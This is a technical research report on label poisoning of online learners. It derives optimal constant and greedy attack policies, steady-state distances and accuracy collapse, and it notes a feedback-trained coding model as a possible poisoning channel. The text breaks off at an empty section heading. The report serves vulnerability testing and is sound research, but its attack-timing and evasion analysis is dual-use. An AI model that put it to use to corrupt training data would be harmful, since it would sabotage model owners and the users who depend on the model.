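# Label poisoning of online learners: comparing constant, greedy, reinforcement-learned and clairvoyant attackers

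## The learner, the attacker and what each attacker knows

Online learning trains a model on data that arrive in a stream. The model receives a small batch of examples, updates its parameters once and discards the batch. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, which the training algorithm can pass over many times. Both usually update the parameters by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm measures the model's error on the current batch (the loss), computes which direction to move the parameters to reduce it, and moves them a short way in that direction. Here, "online learner" means a model that takes one such step on every incoming batch and uses each batch only once.

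In supervised learning, every example carries a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Label poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these labels. An attacker who can change labels in the stream can steer the model while it trains, without touching its code or parameters. The attacker can also see what the last change did and adjust the next one, so Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider online poisoning potentially more severe than offline poisoning.

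Researchers measure how vulnerable a learner is by running simulated attackers against it, with increasing knowledge and computation. The simplest attacker moves every label the same fraction of the way towards the attacker's target, and the best informed knows every example that will arrive. If an attacker that needs little computation does nearly as much harm as the all-knowing one, the learner is vulnerable to quite ordinary opponents. If only the all-knowing one succeeds, the test is weak evidence of a practical threat. Both conclusions depend on what each attacker knows and what it is trying to minimise.

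### How corrupted labels enter a stream

Poisoning is most dangerous where nobody fully controls the data sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, gives federated learning, web-scraped datasets and crowdsourced labelling as examples. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send their updates to a central server, which combines them. In crowdsourced labelling, paid or volunteer workers attach the labels, and often they can change nothing else. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe workers who label a predefined set of images. An upstream pipeline has already fixed the features and the permitted labels form a short list, so a dishonest worker can only choose a wrong label from that list.

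User feedback is the third channel, and it can now change a deployed model's weights quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into reward signals and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. The post reports no poisoning.

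Composer differs considerably from the learner analysed below. It trains on rewards instead of labels, Jackson and colleagues need large batches because the rewards are noisy, and each candidate version has to pass a set of evaluations before release. A hostile user would therefore have to outweigh many honest users, and the resulting version would still have to pass the evaluations. The attacker in the theoretical model faces neither obstacle, because it can change every label in the batch, a batch may hold a single example, and the learner has no defence.

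### Where the framework comes from

Three papers developed this setting. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studied linear classifiers trained by online gradient descent. Its attacker knows the whole stream, including the order, and may alter at most K examples. The paper separated a semi-online goal, where only the final classifier matters, from a fully-online goal, where every classifier along the way counts. Zhang and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who doesn't know the future stream, and recast the attack as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. Their supervised experiments altered features. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) applied the control approach to labels, in a case simple enough to yield formulas, and extended the experiments to neural networks.

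Later work has gone in other directions. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, were motivated by models tuned on feedback from untrusted users. They derived certified bounds, which are proofs that no attacker of a given kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi restricted the attacker to flipping a limited number of class labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists attacks on incrementally updated models, and poisoning that builds up gradually over many learning cycles, as future work.

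### Teacher, student and attacker

The model of Margiotta and colleagues has three parties. The teacher is a fixed function that represents the environment. It takes an input x, a list of D numbers, and returns the clean label. The student is the online learner. The attacker sits between them and tries to make the student compute a different function, called the target. The teacher, student and target share one architecture and differ only in their parameters. This deliberate simplification means the student could match either the teacher or the target perfectly, so any error that remains once training on clean data has settled comes from the attack and not from a student too small for its task.

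At each step a batch of P examples arrives with clean labels, and the attacker chooses one number, the action a. Every label in the batch then becomes

poisoned label = (1 − a) × clean label + a × target label.

With a = 0 the label is unchanged, and with a = 1 the learner receives exactly the label that the attacker wants it to predict. In their experiments on linear learners, Margiotta and colleagues let a range from −2 to 3, so the attacker can overshoot. The loss is half the squared error between the learner's predictions and the poisoned labels, averaged over the batch. The learner updates its parameters by taking a gradient descent step on this loss with learning rate η.

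The simplest learner is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and divides by √D, which keeps the scale of the output the same for any D. With D = 1, the prediction is a single weight w times x. Suppose the teacher's weight is 1 and the target's is −1, a case that Margiotta and colleagues use to draw their attack policies. The attacker wants every prediction to have the wrong sign. If the learner has finished training on clean data, so that w = 1, and the next input is x = 1, then the clean label is 1 and the target label is −1. An action of 0.5 gives a poisoned label of 0. The learner predicts 1, so its error is 1, and with η = 0.02 the update lowers the weight from 1 to 0.98 (calculated here, like every figure in this example).

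One poisoned label has moved the learner a hundredth of the way to the target. The relative distance d measures this progress. It is the root-mean-square gap between the learner's predictions and the clean labels, divided by the root-mean-square gap between the target labels and the clean labels. In the example, d = (1 − w)/2 for w ≤ 1, so w = 0.98 gives d = 0.01, w = 0 gives d = 0.5 and w = −1 gives d = 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output goes from always right to always wrong as d passes 0.5.

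A weakness of d is that it measures how far the learner is from the clean function but ignores the direction. A learner that computes the target function has d = 1, but in the example so would a learner with a weight of 3, which has moved away from the target. The attacker's own costs do take direction into account.

### What the attacker pays

The attacker wants the learner near the target and wants to change the labels as little as possible. Margiotta and colleagues express each goal as a cost function.

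nefarious cost = ½ × batch average of (learner's prediction − target label)²

perturbation cost = ½ × C × E × a²

Here E is the average squared gap between target labels and clean labels, which is also the denominator of d, and C is the cost of action, which sets how heavily the attacker penalizes label changes. Attack strength is 1/C. The running cost at a step is the sum of the perturbation cost and the nefarious cost, and lower is better for the attacker. The factor E makes a given value of C comparable across near and distant targets. In the example, moving the target weight from −1 to 0 reduces E from 4 to 1, which cuts both the perturbation cost of any action and the nefarious cost of a learner that is not attacked to a quarter of their previous values.

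If the learner is linear and lies on the line between the clean and target functions, and the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the average running cost simplifies to (E/2) × (C a² + (1 − d)²). The table applies the formulas to the one-dimensional example with C = 1, batches of one and η = 0.02. Its entries are averages over the possible inputs, calculated for this report.

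| Situation | Weight w | Relative distance d | Perturbation cost | Nefarious cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 0.5, first poisoned batch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| a = 0.5, after 16 updates | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.99 |
| a = 0.5, once the learner has settled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a = 1, once the learner has settled | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

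Moving the learner all the way to the target is no better for this attacker than leaving it alone, because the cost of changing the labels cancels the whole gain. Moving it halfway costs much less, but it takes 16 updates before a step under attack costs less than a step without one, and about 35 before the accumulated costs are equal.

How much such early losses matter depends on how the attacker discounts later costs. The objective is the expected sum of running costs, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step that has passed. Margiotta and colleagues set γ = 0.995, which halves the weight of a cost after about 138 steps. They assume that the steady state, the long-run regime in which the learner's average parameters stop moving, dominates the total. This is only roughly true in their settings. The linear learner's relaxation time, D/η, is 50 steps in most of their experiments,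 and the first 50 steps carry about 22 per cent of the total discounted weight (both calculated here). They measure performance in the steady state, so the assumption affects what the attackers optimise more than how the paper ranks them.

Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, which gives a half-life of about 69 steps. They put the balancing weight λ on the nefarious cost instead of the perturbation cost, so a large λ corresponds to a small C. Their costs also take other forms, such as the cosine of the angle between the learner's parameters and the target's, so raw costs from the two papers are not comparable.

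### Why attack labels and not inputs

An attacker who rewrites inputs has to choose a value for every number in the input. A small greyscale image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784. Zhang and colleagues compressed their larger datasets to 30 dimensions to reduce the running time, but a 20-step plan for rewriting inputs still has 600 unknowns, while a plan of 20 label actions has 20 (calculated here). Margiotta and colleagues point out that having fewer unknowns matters more in a stream than offline, because the attacker must decide before the next batch arrives.

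The best poisoned label can also be easier to compute than the best altered input. Under squared error, the gradient is the prediction error times a factor that does not involve the label. The poisoned label is a straight-line function of a, so the learner's next parameters are too, for neural networks as well as linear learners. If the learner is linear, the cost one step ahead is a parabola in a, and the attacker can find its minimum with a formula. An altered input affects both the prediction and the factor that multiplies the error, so the attacker usually has to search for the best value numerically.

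An attacker who can change only labels has less control over the learner's updates than one who can change features. In a linear learner, changing an example's label can change the size of the weight update and reverse its direction, but the update always lies along the input vector, which the attacker cannot choose. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe this limit more generally: the gradients an attacker can produce by changing labels are a small subset of those possible by altering features, and a still smaller subset of those a participant can send by submitting made-up gradients. Label attacks require little computation and access, but this does not mean that they do more damage per change.

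The two kinds of attack also overlap. For the classifiers that Wang and Chaudhuri studied, the examples (x, y) and (−x, −y) produce the same update, so negating an input has the same effect as flipping its label. This let them hold every label fixed and optimise only the features.

### The attack as a sequence of decisions

Zhang and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which someone acts repeatedly on a system that also changes by chance. The state consists of the learner's current parameters and the batch that has just arrived. In the label version, the action is a. The learner's update rule then determines the new parameters without randomness, while the new batch is a fresh draw from the data distribution, which neither the attacker nor the learner can influence. The cost in this process is the running cost.

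A policy assigns an action to every possible state, and the best policy has the lowest expected discounted cost. If the batches are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, the best action depends only on the current state, because how the learner reached its present parameters does not affect what happens next.

Bose and colleagues use the same description, but their state contains only the learner's parameters. Their attacker commits to a poisoned example before knowing whether the learner will receive that example or a clean one, so it cannot use the incoming data to choose. It can pick any example from a permitted set, with no penalty for changes, and maximises the long-run average damage.

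For every attacker in the comparison, a step begins when a batch arrives, while the learner still has the parameters that earlier batches gave it. The attacker then chooses the action a, and the learner updates afterwards. The nefarious cost of the current step depends on the old parameters, so a cannot lower it, and a can only raise the current perturbation cost. With both costs defined as above, an attacker who minimised the current running cost alone would therefore never change a label. In the notation of Wang and Chaudhuri, the derivative of the classifier at step t with respect to an example at step i is zero whenever i is t or later. For earlier examples, it is a product of factors, one for each update in between.

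In the one-dimensional example those factors average 0.98. Changing one label from 1 to 0 has an action cost of 0.5 and lowers the learner's weight by 0.02, which reduces the average nefarious cost at the next step by 0.04. If the attacker then does nothing more, the learner drifts slowly back towards the clean function, and about 36 per cent of the displacement remains after 50 further steps. With a discount factor of 0.995, the total reduction over all future steps is about 1.6, more than three times the action cost (calculated here). An attacker that counted only the next step, with no extra weight, would reject the action because 0.04 is less than 0.5.

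### What each attacker has to know

All the active attackers need the clean labels of the current batch and a target function, but their other requirements differ. The entries below follow Margiotta and colleagues' definitions, except for the planning attacker, which comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Attacker | Future data | Past samples | Learner's current parameters | Learner's update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
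| None | no | no | no | no |
| Constant | no | only to tune the action beforehand | no | only to tune the action beforehand |
| Greedy | no | yes, to estimate the next step's cost and tune the future weight | yes, at every step | yes, for one step ahead |
| Planning | no | yes, to simulate the coming stream | yes, at every step | yes, for every step of the plan |
| Reinforcement-learned | no | yes, to train the policy | yes, as an input to the policy | no formula, but a learner or a simulator to practise on |
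| Clairvoyant | yes, all of it | no | only the starting parameters | yes, for the whole stream |

Two of the columns are partly interchangeable. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper knows the learner's initial parameters, its update rule and all the data so far. Because the update is deterministic, the attacker can calculate the current parameters without reading them from the learner. It can no longer do this once it misses a batch, which would be normal in federated training.

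The past samples come from before the attack. In the experiments of Margiotta and colleagues, the learner first trains on clean data until it converges, and the attacker calibrates during this time. Zhang and colleagues start the attack on a learner with random parameters. In their experiments on real datasets, they give the planning and reinforcement-learned attackers 1,000 clean examples in advance.

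Whether it is reasonable to give an attacker the learner's parameters at every step depends on the purpose of the analysis. Wang and Chaudhuri make a still stronger assumption, which they justify on the grounds that secrecy is a poor defence and that outsiders can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. Bose and colleagues place no limit on what their attacker knows, which is right for a bound that has to hold in the worst case. That is too generous for an estimate of likely damage, so a tester making such an estimate should at least report how the attack performs when the attacker has only an approximate copy of the learner.

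The first column of the table is easier to misread than the others, because knowing the future data can be confused with knowing the distribution they come from. An attacker that knows inputs follow a standard normal distribution can average over all possible futures and so, in principle, find the best policy, but it does not know whether the next input will be 0.3 or −2.1. The clairvoyant attacker knows every future input. In the example, this makes a substantial difference at any single step, because the effect of a given action on a fully trained learner grows with the square of the input, so the same a moves the weight 49 times as far at −2.1 as at 0.3 (calculated here). Zhang and colleagues use "clairvoyant" in both senses. In their experiments it describes an attacker that has the whole data sequence, but in their conclusion it describes one that knows the distribution.

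Realistic attackers have neither, and estimate the distribution from past samples. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse this makes their attacks. If the total absolute difference between the estimated and the true distribution is ε, the best policy for the estimate does worse than the best policy for the true distribution by at most γ × M × ε / (1 − γ)², where M is the largest possible running cost. The loss therefore shrinks to zero as samples accumulate. But the bound is hardly usable as a number. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it comes to 99 M, and the worst total that any attacker can run up is 100 M (calculated here). The evidence that estimated distributions are good enough comes from experiments, not from this theorem.

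Those experiments all assume that every example is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, which favours the attackers that rely on estimates. Margiotta and colleagues list correlated and shifting streams among the open problems. On such a stream, past samples would mislead the greedy and planning attackers, as well as any policy trained on old data, but the clairvoyant attacker would be unaffected. A tester who finds a small gap between them on a stationary stream should arguably expect at least as large a gap elsewhere.

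## The baselines: no attack and the constant attacker

A comparison of attackers needs two baselines. The first is the cost that an attacker accumulates by leaving every label alone. The second is the constant attacker, which applies one fixed action at every step and looks at neither the learner nor the data once the attack has begun. An attacker that reads the learner's parameters at every step must beat the constant attacker, not just no attack, to show that reading them helps.

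The founding papers used different baselines. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) compared their attacks with an attacker oblivious to the online nature of the data and found that theirs did significantly better. Zhang and colleagues (2019) used no attack and the clairvoyant attacker as the two ends of their scale, but did not include a constant attacker. Margiotta and colleagues (2023) defined one, which lets researchers separate the damage due to steady attack from the damage due to good timing.

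### The cost of doing nothing

A learner that has converged on clean data stays at d = 0 as long as nobody poisons it. All costs below are in units of E, the target's expected squared error, so the cost without an attack is ½ per step.

Zhang and colleagues expected the total cost of no attack to be an upper bound on the total cost of any attacker. This must hold on average for the best policy, because leaving every label alone is itself a policy. But a badly tuned attacker can do worse than no attack, and even a good one can do worse for a while. In several of their logistic regression experiments, the planning and reinforcement-learned attackers had accumulated more cost than no attack by around step 50, and the benefit of their heavy early perturbations came only afterwards.

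The unattacked cost can also change during a run. In a clustering experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the learner's two cluster centres started at −2 and 2, the clean data drew them towards −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. Without an attack, the centres therefore moved away from the target, and their squared distance from it grew fourfold (calculated here). In such cases the tester has to run the unattacked learner on the same stream and record its cost at each step.

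An unattacked run also shows whether the learner has learned anything that an attacker could destroy. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained streaming classifiers on network traffic from Internet of Things devices and replaced a fixed share of the labels with wrong ones. One classifier, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), had an accuracy of 0.942 with clean labels, 0.942 with 40 per cent of the labels changed and 0.058 with all of them changed. Its precision of 0.888 and F1 score of 0.914 on clean labels are what a classifier would get by putting every example into a class that makes up 94.2 per cent of the data (calculated here), so the tree had apparently learned only which class was more common. In a two-class task, an attacker must flip more than half the labels to change that, which would explain the tree's apparent robustness at 40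 per cent. Leveraging bagging, an ensemble method whose clean scores do not fit this pattern, fell from 0.898 to 0.191 at the 40 per cent rate.

### Tuning the constant action

The constant attacker chooses its action before the attack, and during the attack it only has to blend the labels. In the procedure Margiotta and colleagues describe, the attacker draws simulated streams from past samples, runs a copy of the learner on them under a candidate action and adds up the discounted running costs. It searches for the action with the lowest average total.

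For a linear learner, three simulated runs are enough to find the best constant action a. The learner's weights at any later step change linearly with a, so the total cost of a simulated stream is a parabola in a. Runs on the same stream with, say, a = 0, 0.5 and 1 determine the parabola and hence its minimum (worked out here). A neural network's weights depend on a in a more complicated way after the first update, so its attacker needs a finer search.

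### Where the learner settles

Suppose the teacher has weights w_t and the target has weights w*. The clean and target labels are both linear in the input, so a fixed blend of them is linear too. Every poisoned label under a constant action is exactly the output of a linear function with weights

w_t + a × (w* − w_t).

The learner has the same architecture, so it can fit these labels perfectly. Once it does, its error is zero on every poisoned example and no batch changes its weights. For actions between 0 and 1, the learned function then lies a fraction a of the way from the clean function to the target, so d = a. This holds for any batch size, provided the learning rate is low enough for training to converge, and it holds for each run as well as for the average over many.

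On the way there, the average distance after n updates is a × (1 − (1 − η/D)ⁿ). With a relaxation time of 50 steps, the learner covers 99 per cent of the distance in about 228 steps (calculated here), and a tester measuring steady-state costs should discard at least that many. Neural networks do not follow this rule exactly. A third network of the same size generally cannot compute a blend of two networks' outputs, so the learner settles on an approximation and keeps fluctuating as different batches arrive.

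The perfect fit also makes the attack hard to detect from training error. Once a linear learner has settled under a constant attack, this error is zero, just as it was on clean labels, so monitoring it alone would reveal only a disturbance at the start. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reach a related conclusion for models that train on a sequence of tasks with a penalty for moving away from their previous parameters. They proved that for some problems no penalty guarantees convergence to the right model if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, even when each change is bounded in size. They explain that the malicious shift becomes statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change of task. However, they could construct a defence that converges against bounded noise that averages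 out to zero. A constant action is the harmful, consistent kind of shift, because it pushes every label towards the same target function.

### The best constant action

With d = a, the running cost in the steady state is

½ × (C a² + (1 − a)²).

The first term grows with the action and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives C a = 1 − a, so the best constant action and its cost are

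a = 1/(1 + C) and ½ × C/(1 + C).

At C = 1, the attacker moves every label halfway and incurs a cost of 0.25 per step, compared with 0.5 for no attack. The table lists the results for other costs of action, all calculated for this report from the formulas.

| Cost of action C | Attack strength 1/C | Best action a, equal to d | Perturbation cost | Nefarious cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
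| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.413 | 0.455 |
| No attack | – | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The fraction by which the constant attacker reduces the cost, relative to no attack, is also 1/(1 + C), so a constant attacker that cuts the cost by a third has moved the learner a third of the way.

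Small tuning errors matter little. An action that misses the best value by δ adds ½ × (1 + C) × δ² to the running cost, so at C = 1 an error of 0.1 adds 0.01, or 4 per cent. Larger errors can make attacking worse than doing nothing, which happens once a exceeds 2/(1 + C), twice the best value. At C = 3, an attacker who substitutes the target label every time (a = 1) has a running cost of 1.5 per step, three times that of doing nothing, while the tuned constant attacker has a running cost of 0.375 (calculated here). Full substitution needs no tuning, but it is a poor baseline when label changes are heavily penalised, because any other attacker looks good next to it.

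### Why no policy does better with very large batches

So far the attacker has been restricted to a fixed action. Margiotta and colleagues found the best possible sequence of actions against a linear learner that receives very large batches. In that limit, the average over a batch equals the average over the whole input distribution, so the problem is no longer random and the attacker could work out every action in advance. They also let the learning rate go to zero, making time continuous, and allowed the action to be any number.

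Their method is a Lagrangian, a standard way to minimise a cost under a constraint. The cost is the discounted sum of running costs, and the constraint is that the learner's weights must follow gradient descent on the poisoned labels. A multiplier attached to the constraint measures how much the attacker's future costs would fall if the learner were slightly closer to the target. Setting the derivatives with respect to the action, the weights and the multiplier to zero gives three conditions. Rewritten here in terms of d, with m for the multiplier after scaling, they reduce at the steady state to

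C a = m, m = 1 − d, d = a.

By the first condition, the attacker raises the action until the marginal cost equals the value of the extra movement. The second makes movement more valuable the further the learner is from the target, and the third holds because the learner has stopped moving. Together they give C a = 1 − a once more, so

d = a = 1/(1 + C).

This is Result 1 of the paper, and the equations have no other solution. According to the paper, the same procedure could in principle handle non-linear learners, but it may yield several steady states, and proving that one of them is optimal is often hard.

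The best constant action and the best steady-state action are therefore the same. With very large batches, the constant attacker does as well in the long run as an attacker with unlimited knowledge and computing power. A cleverer attacker can do better only before the learner settles or by reacting to individual samples. Reacting to samples matters when batches are small, because an attacker that sees the batch can save its larger actions for the inputs that move the learner most.

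### The sudden loss of accuracy

Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every answer of a classifier that uses only the sign of its output. The target weights are then −w_t, and a learner at distance d has weights (1 − 2d) × w_t. Inserting d = 1/(1 + C) gives

learner's weights = (C − 1)/(C + 1) × w_t.

When C is above 1, the factor is positive, so every prediction has the right sign and accuracy is 1. When C is below 1, the factor is negative, so every prediction has the wrong sign and accuracy is 0. At C = 1, the weights are zero, so the classifier outputs zero for every input.

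Result 2 in the paper is meant to express this, but the printed formula has the step the wrong way round. It gives the accuracy as 1 − H(C − 1), where H is the Heaviside step function, equal to 0 for negative arguments and 1 for positive ones. Read literally, the formula leaves the learner unharmed when changing labels is cheap and ruins it when changing them is expensive. The correct version is

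accuracy = H(C − 1).

The paper's appendix correctly gives the sign of the learner's output as the sign of (C − 1) times the clean output. The surrounding text also correctly places the collapse at attack strengths above about 1. The published conference version contains the same error, so anyone who codes the formula from the paper will get an inverted curve.

The learner itself does not change abruptly at the threshold. As C falls from 1.1 to 0.9, d rises from 0.476 to 0.526 and the running cost falls from 0.262 to 0.237, while accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero (calculated here). Accuracy is therefore a misleading score for ranking attackers, although it may be what the classifier's owner cares about. Margiotta and colleagues observed a similar collapse in accuracy when they attacked a logistic regression classifier that separates real images of handwritten 1s and 7s.

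### Does the steady state really dominate?

Result 1 has no discount factor because it rests on the assumption that steady-state costs dominate the total. But changing a label benefits the attacker only in later steps, so an attacker that discounts those steps should act less forcefully than the formula suggests.

The effect is easy to compute for a linear learner with very large batches. Keeping the discount factor in the three conditions changes the second one to m = r × (1 − d), where

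r = γ(η/D) / (1 − γ(1 − η/D)).

The best plan's long-run action becomes r/(C + r). With γ = 0.995 and a relaxation time of 50 steps, r is about 0.80, and at C = 1 the action is about 0.444 instead of 0.5 (calculated here, like all the figures that follow). The learner would then settle at d = 0.444, and the accuracy threshold would move from C = 1 to C = 0.80.

The best discounted plan starts with an action of about 0.61, when the learner is furthest from the target and each movement is worth most, then decreases it to 0.444. A constant attacker has to use one action throughout, and the best compromise is 0.467. The published tuning procedure minimises the discounted total, so a tester who follows it can expect an action near 0.467 and an accuracy threshold near C = 0.89, neither of which would indicate a bug.

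These differences have little effect on the discounted total. The total is 100 with no attack, 62.9 with a constant action of 0.5, 62.7 with the tuned constant of 0.467 and 62.4 with the best varying plan. Handling the transient perfectly therefore gains less than half a per cent over the tuned constant attacker in this setting, so an attacker can gain a large advantage against the linear learner only by reacting to individual samples.

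The assumption holds less well for slow learners. With the same discount factor and a relaxation time of 100 steps, which Margiotta and colleagues use in some experiments, the long-run action falls to 0.40. At 500 steps it is 0.22, and the steady-state running cost is 0.33 instead of 0.25, so an attacker that optimised its discounted objective perfectly would score about 30 per cent worse in the steady state than a constant attacker set to 0.5. A tester can avoid this by choosing a discount factor whose half-life is many times the relaxation time, or by scoring the attackers on the discounted total they were tuned to minimise.

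## The greedy attacker: looking one step ahead

The greedy attacker chooses a new action for each batch after seeing the batch and the learner's current parameters, but it looks only one step ahead. This lets it take advantage of batches that move the learner much further than others, which a constant attacker cannot do.

### The rule

Margiotta and colleagues (2023) define the greedy action as the value of a that minimises

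perturbation cost of a + g × expected nefarious cost at the next step.

Here g is the future weight, which the attacker fixes before the attack. The nefarious cost of the current step does not appear because a cannot affect it.

To apply the rule, the attacker keeps a copy of the learner and a buffer of past inputs. When a batch arrives, the attacker tests a grid of candidate actions. For each candidate, it blends the labels, updates the copy once and averages the updated copy's nefarious cost over the buffered inputs, which stand in for the next batch. It then multiplies this average by g and adds the perturbation cost. The attacker uses the candidate with the lowest total to alter the real labels.

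The procedure works for any learner whose update the attacker can simulate. Under squared error, the attacker needs to compute only two updates, one with the clean labels and one with the target labels. The updated parameters are a straight-line function of a, so every other candidate is a weighted combination of those two. Most of the remaining computation goes into evaluating the candidates. A grid from −2 to 3 in steps of 0.1 has 51 candidates, so with a buffer of 1,000 inputs the attacker makes 51,000 predictions per step (calculated here).

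### The policy against a linear learner

Suppose a linear learner has standard normal inputs and lies on the line between the clean and target functions, at relative distance d. Let s be the average squared gap between target and clean labels in the current batch, divided by E, the same average over all inputs. The value of s varies from batch to batch but averages 1 over the whole stream. In the one-dimensional example with batches of one, s is x².

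One update moves the learner along the line by

(η/D) × s × (a − d).

A small move towards the target lowers the next nefarious cost by E × (1 − d) times the length of the move, while the action itself costs ½ × C × E × a². Setting the derivative of the greedy attacker's sum to zero gives

C × a = g × (η/D) × (1 − d) × s.

On the left is the marginal cost of a larger action and on the right is its marginal benefit. With a future weight of D/η, which the next subsection derives, the policy becomes

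a = (1 − d) × s / C.

The attacker therefore pushes harder when the learner is far from the target, and hardest on batches whose clean and target labels differ most. When this gap is large, the same action changes the label more. The same error in the label also moves the weights further, because the input that produced the gap is large in the direction that separates the two functions.

This derivation ignores the square of the move, which is negligible at small learning rates. Keeping it, and allowing the learner to be off the line, gives the exact policy:

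a = g × (η/D) × M / (C × E + g × S).

M is the batch average of (target label − clean label) × (target label − the prediction the learner would make after an update on clean labels). S is the mean squared difference, over all inputs, between the predictions of a learner updated with a = 1 and one updated with a = 0. Margiotta and colleagues also give the linear policy in closed form, but this arrangement of it is the report's own.

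The table shows results calculated for this report by applying the exact policy to the one-dimensional example, with C = 1, η = 0.02, a batch size of one and a future weight of 50.

| Input x | s | Action at d = 0 | Action at d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| −2.1 | 4.41 | 3.18 | 1.00 |

With Margiotta and colleagues' upper limit on the action, the attacker would use 3 instead of 3.18.

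The greedy attacker's preference for large gaps depends on how the framework defines the perturbation cost. This cost is proportional to E × a², where E is an average over all inputs, so an action of 0.5 has the same cost whether it shifts a sample's label by 0.1 or by 4. If the cost were based on the actual squared change in the labels, it would be ½ × C × E × s × a². Then s would cancel from both sides of the condition above, and the greedy policy would be a = (1 − d)/C for every batch, which in the steady state is exactly the best constant action (worked out here). A tester should therefore decide which definition is realistic before drawing strong conclusions from a greedy attacker's advantage. If a detector flags labels by how far they are from a plausible value, the second definition is probably more realistic.

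### What the future weight stands for

A poisoned label has a lasting effect. If the later actions stay as they were, each further update shrinks the displacement by a factor of 1 − η/D, as the learner drifts back towards where it would have been. The total effect, counted in multiples of the effect at the next step, is

1 + (1 − η/D) + (1 − η/D)² + … = D/η.

The greedy attacker uses the nefarious cost at the next step, multiplied by a weight of D/η, to represent the costs at all later steps. This weight is the relaxation time, so it is 50 when the relaxation time is 50 steps.

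The calculation treats later actions as fixed, but a greedy attacker pushes less when it finds the learner closer to the target. The calculation still holds near the best steady state, because the attacker has already balanced the cost of a slightly larger action against its benefit, so a small change in later actions leaves the total cost unchanged to first order.

A discount factor γ makes later steps count less, so the weight becomes γ / (1 − γ(1 − η/D)). This is about 40 for γ = 0.995 and a relaxation time of 50 steps (calculated here).

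In control theory, this is one-step lookahead with an approximate cost-to-go, a function that estimates all future costs from the state the system is about to enter. *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) states that a single step of lookahead gives the optimal policy if the cost-to-go is exact, and that a reasonably close approximation should already work well. The greedy attacker uses the next nefarious cost times g as its approximation, so looking only one step ahead is not a handicap if this product reflects all future costs.

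### Where the learner settles under a greedy attack

At small learning rates the learner barely moves in any one step, so d stays almost constant while many batches go by. It stops drifting when the average of s × (a − d) is zero. Since s averages 1, this means that the average of s × a equals d. Inserting the greedy action a = (1 − d) × s / C gives

(1 − d) × (average of s²) / C = d.

For normal inputs, s is the mean of P squared standard normal variables, and the average of s² is 1 + 2/P, or (P + 2)/P. Solving for d gives Result 3 of Margiotta and colleagues:

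d = 1 / (1 + C × P/(P + 2)).

Comparing this with the constant attacker's d = 1/(1 + C) shows what choosing the moment is worth. The greedy attacker gets the learner as far as a constant attacker would if label changes were cheaper by a factor of P/(P + 2). For single samples the factor is a third, and it tends to 1 as batches grow. The running cost in the steady state, in units of E, follows from the same substitution:

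½ × C / (C + (P + 2)/P).

The next table uses C = 1 and assumes the small-learning-rate limit. The values of d come from Result 3, and the other columns were calculated for this report.

| Batch size P | Relative distance d | Average action | Perturbation cost | Nefarious cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.227 |
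| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Best constant action, any P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

With single samples, the greedy attacker moves the learner 1.5 times as far as the constant attacker does, with half the average action and half the running cost. It does this by acting strongly on only a few samples. Half of all samples receive an action below about 0.11. About one in 22 receives an action above 1, and these supply 55 per cent of the average of s × a, the quantity that holds the learner near the target (calculated here).

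Those large actions push the label past the target, which a real attacker may be unable to do if, for instance, labels have a fixed range. Capping the action at 1 preserves most of the advantage, though it lowers d from 0.75 to about 0.68 and raises the running cost from 0.125 to about 0.139 (calculated here).

A sign classifier suddenly loses accuracy at C = 1 under a constant attack and at C = (P + 2)/P under a greedy one. The greedy threshold is 3 for single samples (P = 1) and 1.2 for batches of ten (P = 10), as calculated here. A learner that updates on every example can therefore lose all its accuracy at a third of the attack strength that a constant attacker would need.

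The factor (P + 2)/P comes from the normal distribution. In the one-dimensional learner, other input distributions replace it with their own average of s². For inputs spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, the average for single samples is 1.8 instead of 3, which gives d = 0.64 at C = 1. If every input has the same magnitude, the average is 1 and the greedy attacker has no advantage (calculated here). The attacker gains more from heavy-tailed data than from normal data. A tester can estimate the average of s² from a sample of clean and target labels before running any attack, and so predict roughly how much a greedy attacker would gain.

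### What a wrong future weight costs

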